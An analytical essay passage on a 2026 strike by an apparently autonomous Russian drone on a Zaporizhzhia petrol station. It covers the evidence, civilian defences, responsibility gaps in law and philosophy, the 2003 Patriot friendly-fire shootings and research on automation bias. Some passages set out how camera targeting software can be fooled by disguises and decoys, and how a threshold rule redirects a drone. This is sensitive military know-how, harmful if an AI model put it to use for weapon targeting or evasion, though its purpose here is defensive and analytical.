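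Even code from the right drone would show only what the software could do. Investigators would need something like a log of what it recognised to know that it picked a propane tank that morning, and the published accounts mention no log. "Most likely propane tanks" is an inference from the software's training and from what was at the station.

Ukrainian specialists warned about autonomous Molniyas before anyone died, so they are unlikely to have invented them to explain the deaths. In late June, Ukrainian units near Zaporizhzhia used interceptor drones to bring down Molniyas that they said carried AI. According to UNIAN, Russian forces were launching up to ten of these a day on average, at varying hours. On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Molniya with no control antenna. Two days later, he warned that Russia was using autonomous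 Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia.

Several outlets report that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes to experts the broader claim that these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. 24ur, relying on an Austrian newspaper, goes further and calls the strike the world's first documented case of a fully autonomous AI attack killing civilians. Bondar's conditional statement is the safest of these. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

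Russia was very likely flying self-targeting Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia, and it is fairly likely that one of them killed these three people. The least certain claim is that its software had already chosen a propane tank.

### How the city responded

Petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia were preparing for attacks before 6 July. On 23 June, Ivan Fedorov said that every chain had received standard plans covering physical protection, repair kits and, in an emergency, mobile filling stations. UNN reports that the chains were to pay for most of this themselves.

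Much of the city's other protection relied on the drones' radio signals. Soldiers from a group called Eyes Everywhere intercept the video that Russian drones send to their pilots to see where a drone is heading and warn residents. Buses in communities near the front were getting jammers and drone detectors in July, according to Focus' *В Запорожье строят антидроновый туннель, а на маршрутки ставят "мангалы" от FPV* (2026). An autonomous Molniya has no radio link to intercept or jam, and Beskrestnov told residents on 3 July that drone detectors no longer helped.

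Nets work against both piloted and autonomous drones. Zaporizhzhia's defences include about 240 miles (390 kilometres) of netting, much of it over roads. In August, builders began a net tunnel on the edge of the city's Pivdennyi district, and the authorities planned more concrete shelters at bus stops. TSN reports plans for more than 100 kilometres of these tunnels in and around the city by the end of 2026.

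Stopping a Molniya takes a stronger net than stopping a small quadcopter. TSN says a Molniya can carry up to 10 kilograms of explosive, twice 24 Kanal's figure. Soldiers have tested nylon nets that are about twice as strong as the usual plastic ones, sometimes in several layers. The nets are meant to make the charge go off further from the people below. In one test, a drone with an armour-piercing charge flew into a net and exploded, and the car underneath suffered little damage. Censor.NET's *Anti-drone "traps" in action* includes a photograph, published by Fedorov, of a Molniya tangled in a net over a road in the region.

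Other measures target the software. People have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that drones don't recognise the tanks. Russian troops have painted stripes on their trucks for a similar reason. A person sees through these disguises easily, but Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the software recognises an object less reliably if its training images contained nothing like the new pattern.

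The effect may not last. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the software would need retraining on thousands of images of the new pattern, and that the defenders could then change the pattern again. Minaiev expects the Russians to keep looking for errors and correcting them. This may be slow, because a drone without a transmitter can't send back images. The Russians would have to learn about the sheets from reconnaissance or published photographs.

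### Where a deceived drone goes next

A self-targeting drone that fails to recognise a covered tank can still attack something else, and what it attacks depends on the rule its makers gave it.

In a hypothetical example, the software scores each object from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles something on its target list, ignores scores below 0.6 and attacks the object with the highest score. An uncovered propane tank scores 0.9 and a fuel pump 0.7, so the drone attacks the tank. Covering the tank with plastic sheets lowers its score to 0.4, so the drone instead attacks the fuel pump, where drivers stand to fill their cars. This could happen at a real station, because local services told reporters that the Russian drones' targets included both fuel pumps and propane tanks.

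If the pump had scored only 0.5, nothing would have passed the threshold. The drone might have searched further away, dived at a stored position or flown on until its battery ran out. The people putting up the sheets can't predict which, because they don't know the rule the drone follows when it finds no target. Covering the pumps as well would protect the station better, but could send the drone towards something else that resembles a tank, such as a parked fuel lorry.

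The sheets may still be worth using, because burning propane could be worse than a hit on almost anything else nearby, and a drone that finds no target may come down somewhere empty. But a test that measured only how often drones hit the tanks would not count any harm to whatever they hit instead.

Decoys give defenders more control over where a drone goes. In occupied parts of Ukraine, Russian troops have put uniformed mannequins beside roads, some in pickup trucks with mock machine guns, apparently to draw in Ukrainian drones that recognise targets by camera. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) notes that there is no reliable data on whether this works. Zaporizhzhia could try placing dummy propane tanks on empty ground. The tanks would have to be close enough to a petrol station for an approaching drone's camera to see them,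 and a built-up district may have no empty ground that close.

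## Who is responsible when a drone chose the target

A responsibility gap exists when somebody should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Philosophers began describing such gaps about twenty years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Their argument is harder to apply to that strike than it first appears, because people chose the petrol station, leaving the software to choose, at most, what to hit there.

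### How everyone seems to escape blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer specifies there what the machine will do, and anyone who switches it on accepts the consequences. For example, a candle's owner is to blame if it burns a house down, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is to blame.

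Learning machines upset this arrangement because they keep changing the rules they act on. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and uses them to judge which routes will be easy. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered after landing. Since neither could have predicted the fall, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either. Society must then give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility, where no one can justly be blamed for what the machine does.

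*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war, using the example of an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft made the decision.

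If the programmers warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, whoever uses it anyway takes on the risk. If the weapon also learns, its programmers can't foresee what it will do. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the weapon into action, but if it really chooses its own targets, the order didn't determine who died. Putting the machine on trial would be pointless, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and a machine can't suffer.

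Sparrow's last premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, Sparrow argues, we treat the enemy "like vermin", and grieving relatives never learn who was responsible or why the killing happened. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong, and compares them to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders don't control but understand too little to deserve punishment.

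### How much depends on the word "choose"

Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can fully predict it, then using it is like firing long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who ordered the fire is responsible. The responsibility gap appears only if the machine's choices are its own in some stronger sense, which Sparrow admits "must remain somewhat mysterious". Lundgren and Wood deny that machines make choices in any such sense, and *Warfare* describes all existing weapons as tools.

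A Molniya that compares camera images with a list of objects is clearly in the same category as artillery, so by Sparrow's own reasoning, the officer who sent it is responsible.

Matthias's version of the argument requires only that the machine be unpredictable, so this reply doesn't refute it. But the Molniya is a poor example of a machine that learns while operating, because nobody has shown that it learns in flight. Its makers reportedly trained it in virtual reality before launch, so they could have measured how often it went wrong.

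For weapons, error rates seem to help a lot, although Matthias thinks such figures don't help because a statistic can't guarantee against a particular error. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object on 1% of its flights. An operator who launches one can honestly expect it to attack the right thing, but a general who approves 500 flights should expect about five wrong attacks, and the chance of having none is below 1%. The general can't say which flights will go wrong, but has still accepted about five wrong attacks to get the other 495.

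### Replies that put the blame on people

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. This seems right. Even a commander who has no say over which van the drone hits still decides whether to launch it. Similarly, someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground is responsible for the bite, despite not choosing which child gets bitten. Whoever knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon would then be responsible for the harm it does.

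The dog is an easy case because everyone knows what it is likely to do. A well-tested drone that makes one freak mistake is a harder case, since being able to ground it doesn't show that launching it was wrong. Wood and Rebera offer a more workable standard, under which using a system whose workings nobody can inspect may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to danger. How much blame a commander deserves then depends on how large the risk was and how much the commander knew about it.

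Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that responsibility is shared across the military chain of command. One officer approves a type of drone, another picks the area, and a technician loads the images, and each is responsible for their own part. The weakness of this approach is that each decision may be reasonable by itself even when the combination kills someone.

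In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person who takes a prestigious office agree in advance to accept the blame for whatever the machine does, even with no other connection to the harm. This addresses Sparrow's objection that blaming the commander is unfair, since the commander would have agreed to it. But agreeing to be punished for something doesn't make a person guilty of it, and a victim's family may feel that the person being punished only volunteered to take the blame.

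The 2026 essay *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* argues that soldiers' decisions under stress have always been opaque too, and that software can keep a better record of what it considered and rejected. That is true of software on a server, but a drone with no radio link stores its record on board, so the record is lost when the drone hits its target, unless the warhead fails to explode.

### War crimes and the choice of a petrol station

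Criminal responsibility depends mostly on the accused's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires that the accused meant to do the act and either meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Carelessness isn't normally enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was readier to convict people who attacked civilians recklessly, so a conviction can depend on which court hears the case.

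The obvious charge for the Zaporizhzhia attack is intentionally attacking a civilian object. The crime is directing the attack, so it doesn't matter that the drone hit a wall beside the station, or whether the software was searching for a propane tank or a fuel pump. Both are part of the station the operators chose.

Their best defence would be that the station was a lawful target. A petrol station can become one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Army lorries may have filled up there, for example. But Russia was attacking so many petrol stations that it seems more likely to have been targeting fuel supplies in general than judging each station separately.

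Even when the target is lawful, attackers have to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain, choose weapons that reduce those deaths where they can, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The operators gave up any chance of calling off this attack when they launched a drone with no control link. Russian forces were also sending fibre-optic drones into the city, so they had weapons that a pilot could have turned away.

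Nearly all of the blame can therefore be assigned without knowing what the software did. The same people would be guilty if the drone had been pre-programmed, which helps prosecutors because there is little evidence of what the software did that morning. The software's choice may have affected how many people died, and a judge could consider that in sentencing. With the software in control, nobody could reconsider the attack when Tetiana Bubynets ran, but the people who decided to launch without a link are responsible for that too.

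The software may even help prosecutors show intent. They usually have to infer a pilot's intentions from intercepted conversations or video, but here they could use the code that Ukrainian specialists say they recovered. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the New York Times investigation of the strike, that the targets listed in the code included propane tanks. A target list written before launch is good evidence of what its writer wanted to hit.

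Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case over the attack for a violation of the laws of war involving intentional killing, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax. They would still have to find out who launched the drone. Prosecutors could also pursue more senior people, as the ICC did in 2024 when it issued arrest warrants for four Russian figures, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Russia doesn't accept the court's authority and is very unlikely to hand anyone over.

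### What a commander should have known

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is also guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule fits Zaporizhzhia, where the operators' superiors could have stopped the attacks on petrol stations. It is hard to apply when only the software went wrong, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one.

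*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cyber weapons, distinguishes two problems. The first is that the system carrying out the attack can't form criminal intent. The second is that the commander authorises the system some time before it attacks, and so can deny knowing what it would do.

The paper is inconsistent about which problem existing law can solve. It says that the law deals with missing intent but not with delay, then calls missing intent "more stubborn". Both statements make sense if they concern different defendants. Missing intent is an obstacle to convicting a person but not to holding a state responsible, because a state can be responsible without anyone having a guilty mind.

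A court may not accept that a commander who knew what a weapon could do should also have known what it would do. Malik and colleagues warn that judges have rejected a similar argument. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges ruled that negligence wasn't enough and that a superior needed to have information that gave notice of crimes. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but a commander may get no warning before a fast weapon does harm.

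The paper also quotes the judges' statement that knowing of a risk, "however low", is not enough. They were discussing people who *order* crimes, and went on to accept that awareness of a substantial likelihood of a crime could be enough. This second standard may be more useful for drones, because an officer who orders a launch knowing that the software usually picks the wrong object would have trouble claiming not to have foreseen the result.

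The drone's flight time does little to excuse its operators in the Zaporizhzhia case. At a hypothetical 25 metres per second, a drone would need more than nine minutes to cover the 14 kilometres from the front to the petrol station, long enough for a driver to arrive, fill up and leave. Although the operators couldn't know who would be at the pumps, they could have expected a city petrol station to have customers in the morning.

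### Making a state or a manufacturer pay

International law treats what a state's armed forces do as the state's own conduct. Malik and colleagues point out that it makes no difference which soldier or machine carried out the attack. The much stricter test of "effective control" applies to groups outside the state, such as a militia it supports. If the attack was unlawful, Russia is responsible, and nobody has to identify the crew or prove what the software chose.

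Getting Russia to pay is much harder, because international courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage, where Ukrainians can record claims against Russia, including for the death of a close relative, but the register doesn't pay compensation.

Malik and colleagues want governments to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. They examined six such bodies in democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notice today. A similar rule for drones would create a dated record of the approval, making it harder for anyone involved to say later that someone else had decided.

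Suing a manufacturer is difficult even in a country with independent courts. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Relatives sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. An American appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, and that this protected the companies too. Civilian drone companies, by contrast, answer to an aviation regulator in peacetime.

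The most recognisable company linked to the Zaporizhzhia strike is Nvidia, which made the drone's computer. As far as anyone knows, the computer worked as specified, so under Matthias's rule about manuals, the user is responsible. To hold Nvidia responsible, a claimant would have to show that it could have foreseen this use and done something about it. Ukrainian civilians made a similar argument in Texas in December 2025, when they sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments for allegedly doing too little to keep their chips out of Russian weapons.

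The people who trained the drone to look for propane tanks are much easier to blame than Nvidia. Sparrow excuses programmers whose weapon does something they couldn't foresee, but this drone apparently searched for what its programmers had taught it to find. They may be accomplices if they knew where the army meant to use it, but they are in Russia, where no relative of the victims could realistically sue them.

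### A lawful target and an honest mistake

According to Kramer, Russia also aimed autonomous drones at military recruitment centres in Zaporizhzhia. A recruitment centre is probably a lawful target, so this case is a better test of the responsibility gap.

Suppose an army sends a self-targeting drone to attack military vans in a recruitment centre's yard, launching it at night, when the street is usually empty. The software instead selects a bakery van passing the gate, and the strike kills the driver. Nobody wanted to attack a civilian. Who is responsible for the death depends largely on what people knew before the launch.

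| What people knew | Who could be personally to blame | Whether the state is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Tests showed that the software often confuses civilian and military vans | Whoever approved or ordered the launch | Very likely |
| An earlier drone had hit a civilian van, and nobody looked into it | Possibly the commander who ignored the warning | Probably |
| Tests were thorough and had found no such problem | Probably nobody | Perhaps not, if the army took every feasible precaution |

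The gap in responsibility is in the last row, where no one intended the death or had good reason to expect it. The state may not have broken any rule either, because the laws of war allow for some reasonable mistakes. There would be nobody to prosecute, and the driver's family might have no legal claim.

This may not deserve a special name. A careful human pilot could make the same mistake in the dark, and most people would call it a tragic accident. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. A drone that rarely makes inexplicable mistakes would pass that test, but if it made them often, its users would be back in the first row, where people are to blame.

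The middle row is more worrying, because an army can stay out of it by not checking what its drones hit. If blame depends on having received a warning, a commander is less likely to be blamed without one, and drones with no link send back no video of what they hit. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is a partial remedy. It would be better to treat the failure to check as a fault in itself, so that an army that launches such drones and never inspects the results couldn't plead ignorance.

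### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can take the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the control-room operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Both groups made mistakes while using confusing equipment that other people had designed.

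A wartime scenario imagined on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, comes close to a machine choosing the target. An ally's AI system recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. Intelligence staff whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours building the case for it, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander can't fully audit the recommendation but is still answerable under Australian law.

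When a human has approved the attack, there is no responsibility gap, but that person may be held responsible for a mistake somebody else built into the system. The Cove suggests that the commander should repeat back the confidence score and the source of the data before authorising a strike, and that riskier strikes should require a second person's approval. The second approval could help if that person has time to think. Repeating the score doesn't show whether it is right, and a record of the commander saying it could make the commander easier to blame.

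When no human chooses the target, the person most directly involved in the strike is whoever launched the drone. A court could convict the soldier who put a Molniya drone on its launcher without ever holding responsible the officers who approved testing it over a city.

One objection to Elish's idea is that guilty people can use it as an excuse. Any operator, even one who knew that the target was a petrol station, can claim to have been a helpless part of a large system. The idea also describes how blame is misplaced but not who should bear it. Elish offers it mainly as a warning, and it is useful as one. To decide a case, a court would have to ask what the person knew, how long they had, and whether they could have refused.

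### War torts

For cases like the bakery van, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof would make the state pay rather than look for a guilty person. In a 2016 article, she proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody intended them. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Domestic law already treats some dangerous activities this way, so a company that blasts rock near houses may have to pay for broken windows however careful it was. In 2022, Crootof extended the proposal to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

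Without the extension, only autonomous weapons would trigger payment, and the families in Zaporizhzhia would have to prove that software chose the target, which even Ukrainian investigators can't fully do. A state could deny liability by saying that a pilot was flying the drone. A family in Kherson who lost someone to a piloted drone would get nothing, although their loss is the same.

States have sometimes paid compensation without admitting liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, eight years after shooting it down. Such payments are possible even between enemies, but they can take years when they depend on a government's goodwill.

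Critics worry that compensation would let rich states treat killing as an expense, paid by taxpayers, while the officers who approved a bad weapon kept their jobs. War torts would therefore have to work alongside criminal trials, as Crootof intends. Having to pay for each mistaken strike, even when no one could prove negligence, could also make armies more careful. But if the rule covered only autonomous weapons, an army might go back to artillery that kills more civilians but requires no compensation. This is another reason to prefer the 2022 version, which covers other weapons too.

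The hardest objection is that states would have to agree to the scheme. Those that expect to use many drones have the most to lose by joining, and a government that deliberately bombs petrol stations is unlikely to agree to pay for accidental harm. War torts would probably work best in cases like the bakery-van example, where the army tested its software and chose its target lawfully. They would do much less for the families in Zaporizhzhia, who already have a strong claim against Russia but no way to collect on it.

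## The Patriot shootings of 2003 and the limits of a human supervisor

The usual proposal for preventing mistakes by automated weapons is to keep a person in charge who can refuse to fire. One of the best-documented tests of that idea involves the Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots supervised by human crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Official inquiries examined the system's output, the safeguards that failed and the crews' actions. The Patriot isn't a drone, but no self-targeting drone has a comparable public record.

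Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. It fires only if a person authorises it in semi-automatic mode (a human "in the loop"), but fires unless a person stops it in automatic mode (a human "on the loop" at best). Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much easier to make. Hawley argued in 1992 that the Army should be cautious about using this mode, but says he did not persuade it.

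### The British Tornado

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they had to cover the many types of missile available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

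Several safeguards could still have saved the aircraft. One was "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The Tornado's encrypted IFF did not respond, most likely because its power supply had failed, possibly without a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery didn't have them loaded.

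The crew had little chance of getting outside help. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was working by itself. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

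The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training hadn't focused on spotting false alarms. The humans in the loop followed both this training and the rules for self-defence when they approved the attack.

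*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew. The RAF's board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the Army used it. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more useful because radio equipment breaks down fairly often, and a weapon that destroys any aircraft whose IFF has failed needs better safeguards.

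### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A Patriot in automatic mode then couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, a Patriot nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how this happened. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found White's jet instead.

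US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different explanation in a summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also took the jet for a missile and concluded it was heading for them. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

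| | Central Command, in The Washington Post | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the system detected | White's jet | Interference |
| What the command centre ordered | A launch | Launchers to "ready" |
| Did anyone mean to fire? | Yes | No |

Hawley's account seems more likely. The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to study what had gone wrong, and a false signal explains how crews could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary left unexplained. In Central Command's account, the supervisors accepted the system's error, whereas in Hawley's they fired a weapon without meaning to. The standby rule did not prevent this because a routine order had become an order to fire.

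The engagement was too fast for anyone to direct step by step, but a crew can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board found that the crew had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order to fire. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, and White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold the crews responsible. A reprimand would have been a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

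### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls in the Patriot's performance. IFF had worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, warships and radar aircraft shared much less information than people assumed. The Patriot's procedures were also "largely automatic", and its crews had learned to trust the software. These procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

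The Patriot therefore faced the same problem as a drone looking for a few tanks among many tractors. Two of its 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable, even though it shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. For 95% of its engagements to be correct, it could have made only about one mistake in every 87,000 sorties.

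The Defense Science Board recommended giving crews more control. The Air Force, which has authority over Patriot units, went further and barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley says the rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. If they had, the rule could have done serious harm, because the Patriots had almost certainly stopped all nine of the missiles they engaged.

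### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

The former Pentagon official Paul Scharre used the Patriot shootings to explain the risks of weapons with less supervision. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines risk as how likely a weapon is to do something its users didn't intend, combined with how bad the consequences would be. The severity depends on the weapon's "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person could correct it. A person in the loop can usually prevent a second wrong attack, even if they don't prevent the first.

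Scharre compares several anti-radar weapons with the same software fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it can hit only targets in a small area. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, which gives it many more chances to find a wrong target, but it can attack only once. A hypothetical drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If it needed a person's permission before each shot, that person could stop it after the first mistake.

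By this measure, the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia had a fairly low damage potential because it carried one warhead. But armies launch such drones in large numbers, and identical drones are likely to share the same flaws, which makes them vulnerable to common-cause failures.

Suppose 100 pilots each fly one mission a day and attack the wrong object on 1% of missions, for unrelated reasons. They make one wrong attack a day on average, and fewer than one day in a thousand has more than five. Now suppose 100 identical drones fly the same missions and work perfectly except in a certain kind of fog, which occurs on one day in 100 and makes every drone attack the wrong object. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but the wrong attacks come 100 at a time. If some of them hit a neighbouring country's soldiers, they could start a war.

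Scharre thinks diversity protects humans against this kind of mass failure, since thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shooting suggests this protection is weaker when people rely on the same equipment. Crews at two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake within seconds and then took each other's agreement as confirmation. A second or third reviewer helps much less if they are all looking at the same machine's output.

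### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody expected. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between the parts, so a failure in one immediately affects another. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains tight coupling this way in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), and expects many autonomous weapons to have both features.

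The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre describes. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then another valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

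Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shooting fits Perrow's theory well. Radar interference, automatic mode and a new standby rule were each manageable, but together they turned an order to prepare into a launch. The Tornado shooting fits less well, because people knew about the IFF problem beforehand and could have loaded the missing codes or tightened the criteria for classifying a target as a missile. Calling that accident "normal" would understate the responsibility of the people who left those problems unfixed.

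Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it predicts that an accident will happen eventually but not how often, so any number of safe years is compatible with it. The theory's critics point to organisations that run dangerous systems safely for long periods. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call these "high-reliability organisations", and their examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People in these organisations look for small errors before they grow and stay wary when everything seems to be going well.

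Hawley says that Patriot units have never met this standard. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews, and it still moves people to other jobs before they become really proficient. The shootings are therefore weak evidence that accidents are inevitable, because a better-run organisation might have avoided them. But Hawley also warns that constant wariness is hard to maintain, and that several of these organisations had to develop cultures that put them at odds with the larger bodies they belong to. Scharre adds that weapons, unlike nuclear plants, face an enemy who is trying to make them fail. An army that is rapidly training thousands of people to launch cheap drones probably won't train them all to the standard of submarine crews.

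### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the shootings, described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley was not optimistic that crews could stay alert for that minute. People who watch a machine that nearly always works get bored, stop making checks, lose skills they no longer practise, and take longer to understand what is happening when something goes wrong. UNIDIR reports similar problems in aerospace, where automation can increase a person's workload while leaving them less aware of the situation. Hawley considers an automated weapon with a badly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

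Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft in a military scenario. They gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters varied the task's difficulty and how competent they said the adviser was.

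The people who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make a drone's supervisor worse at the job.

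*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, because most soldiers aren't typical members of the public. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course in May 2025, 236 completed the experiment. The paper compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were less prone to misjudge the algorithm and came closer to trusting it as much as it deserved.

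This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training protects people from automation bias. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public had also answered at least two years earlier, and many people became more familiar with AI in between. The cadets typically spent 12 minutes on a survey for a little course credit, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait had one minute, in the middle of the night, to decide whether a missile was about to kill them.

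The Patriot crew were also fully trained, so the content of training matters at least as much as the amount. Army training now includes cases like the 2003 shootings and teaches crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports similar mistakes in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. Friendly fire also remains a concern for American forces, and Central Command reported an incident involving three F-15s in Kuwait in March 2026.

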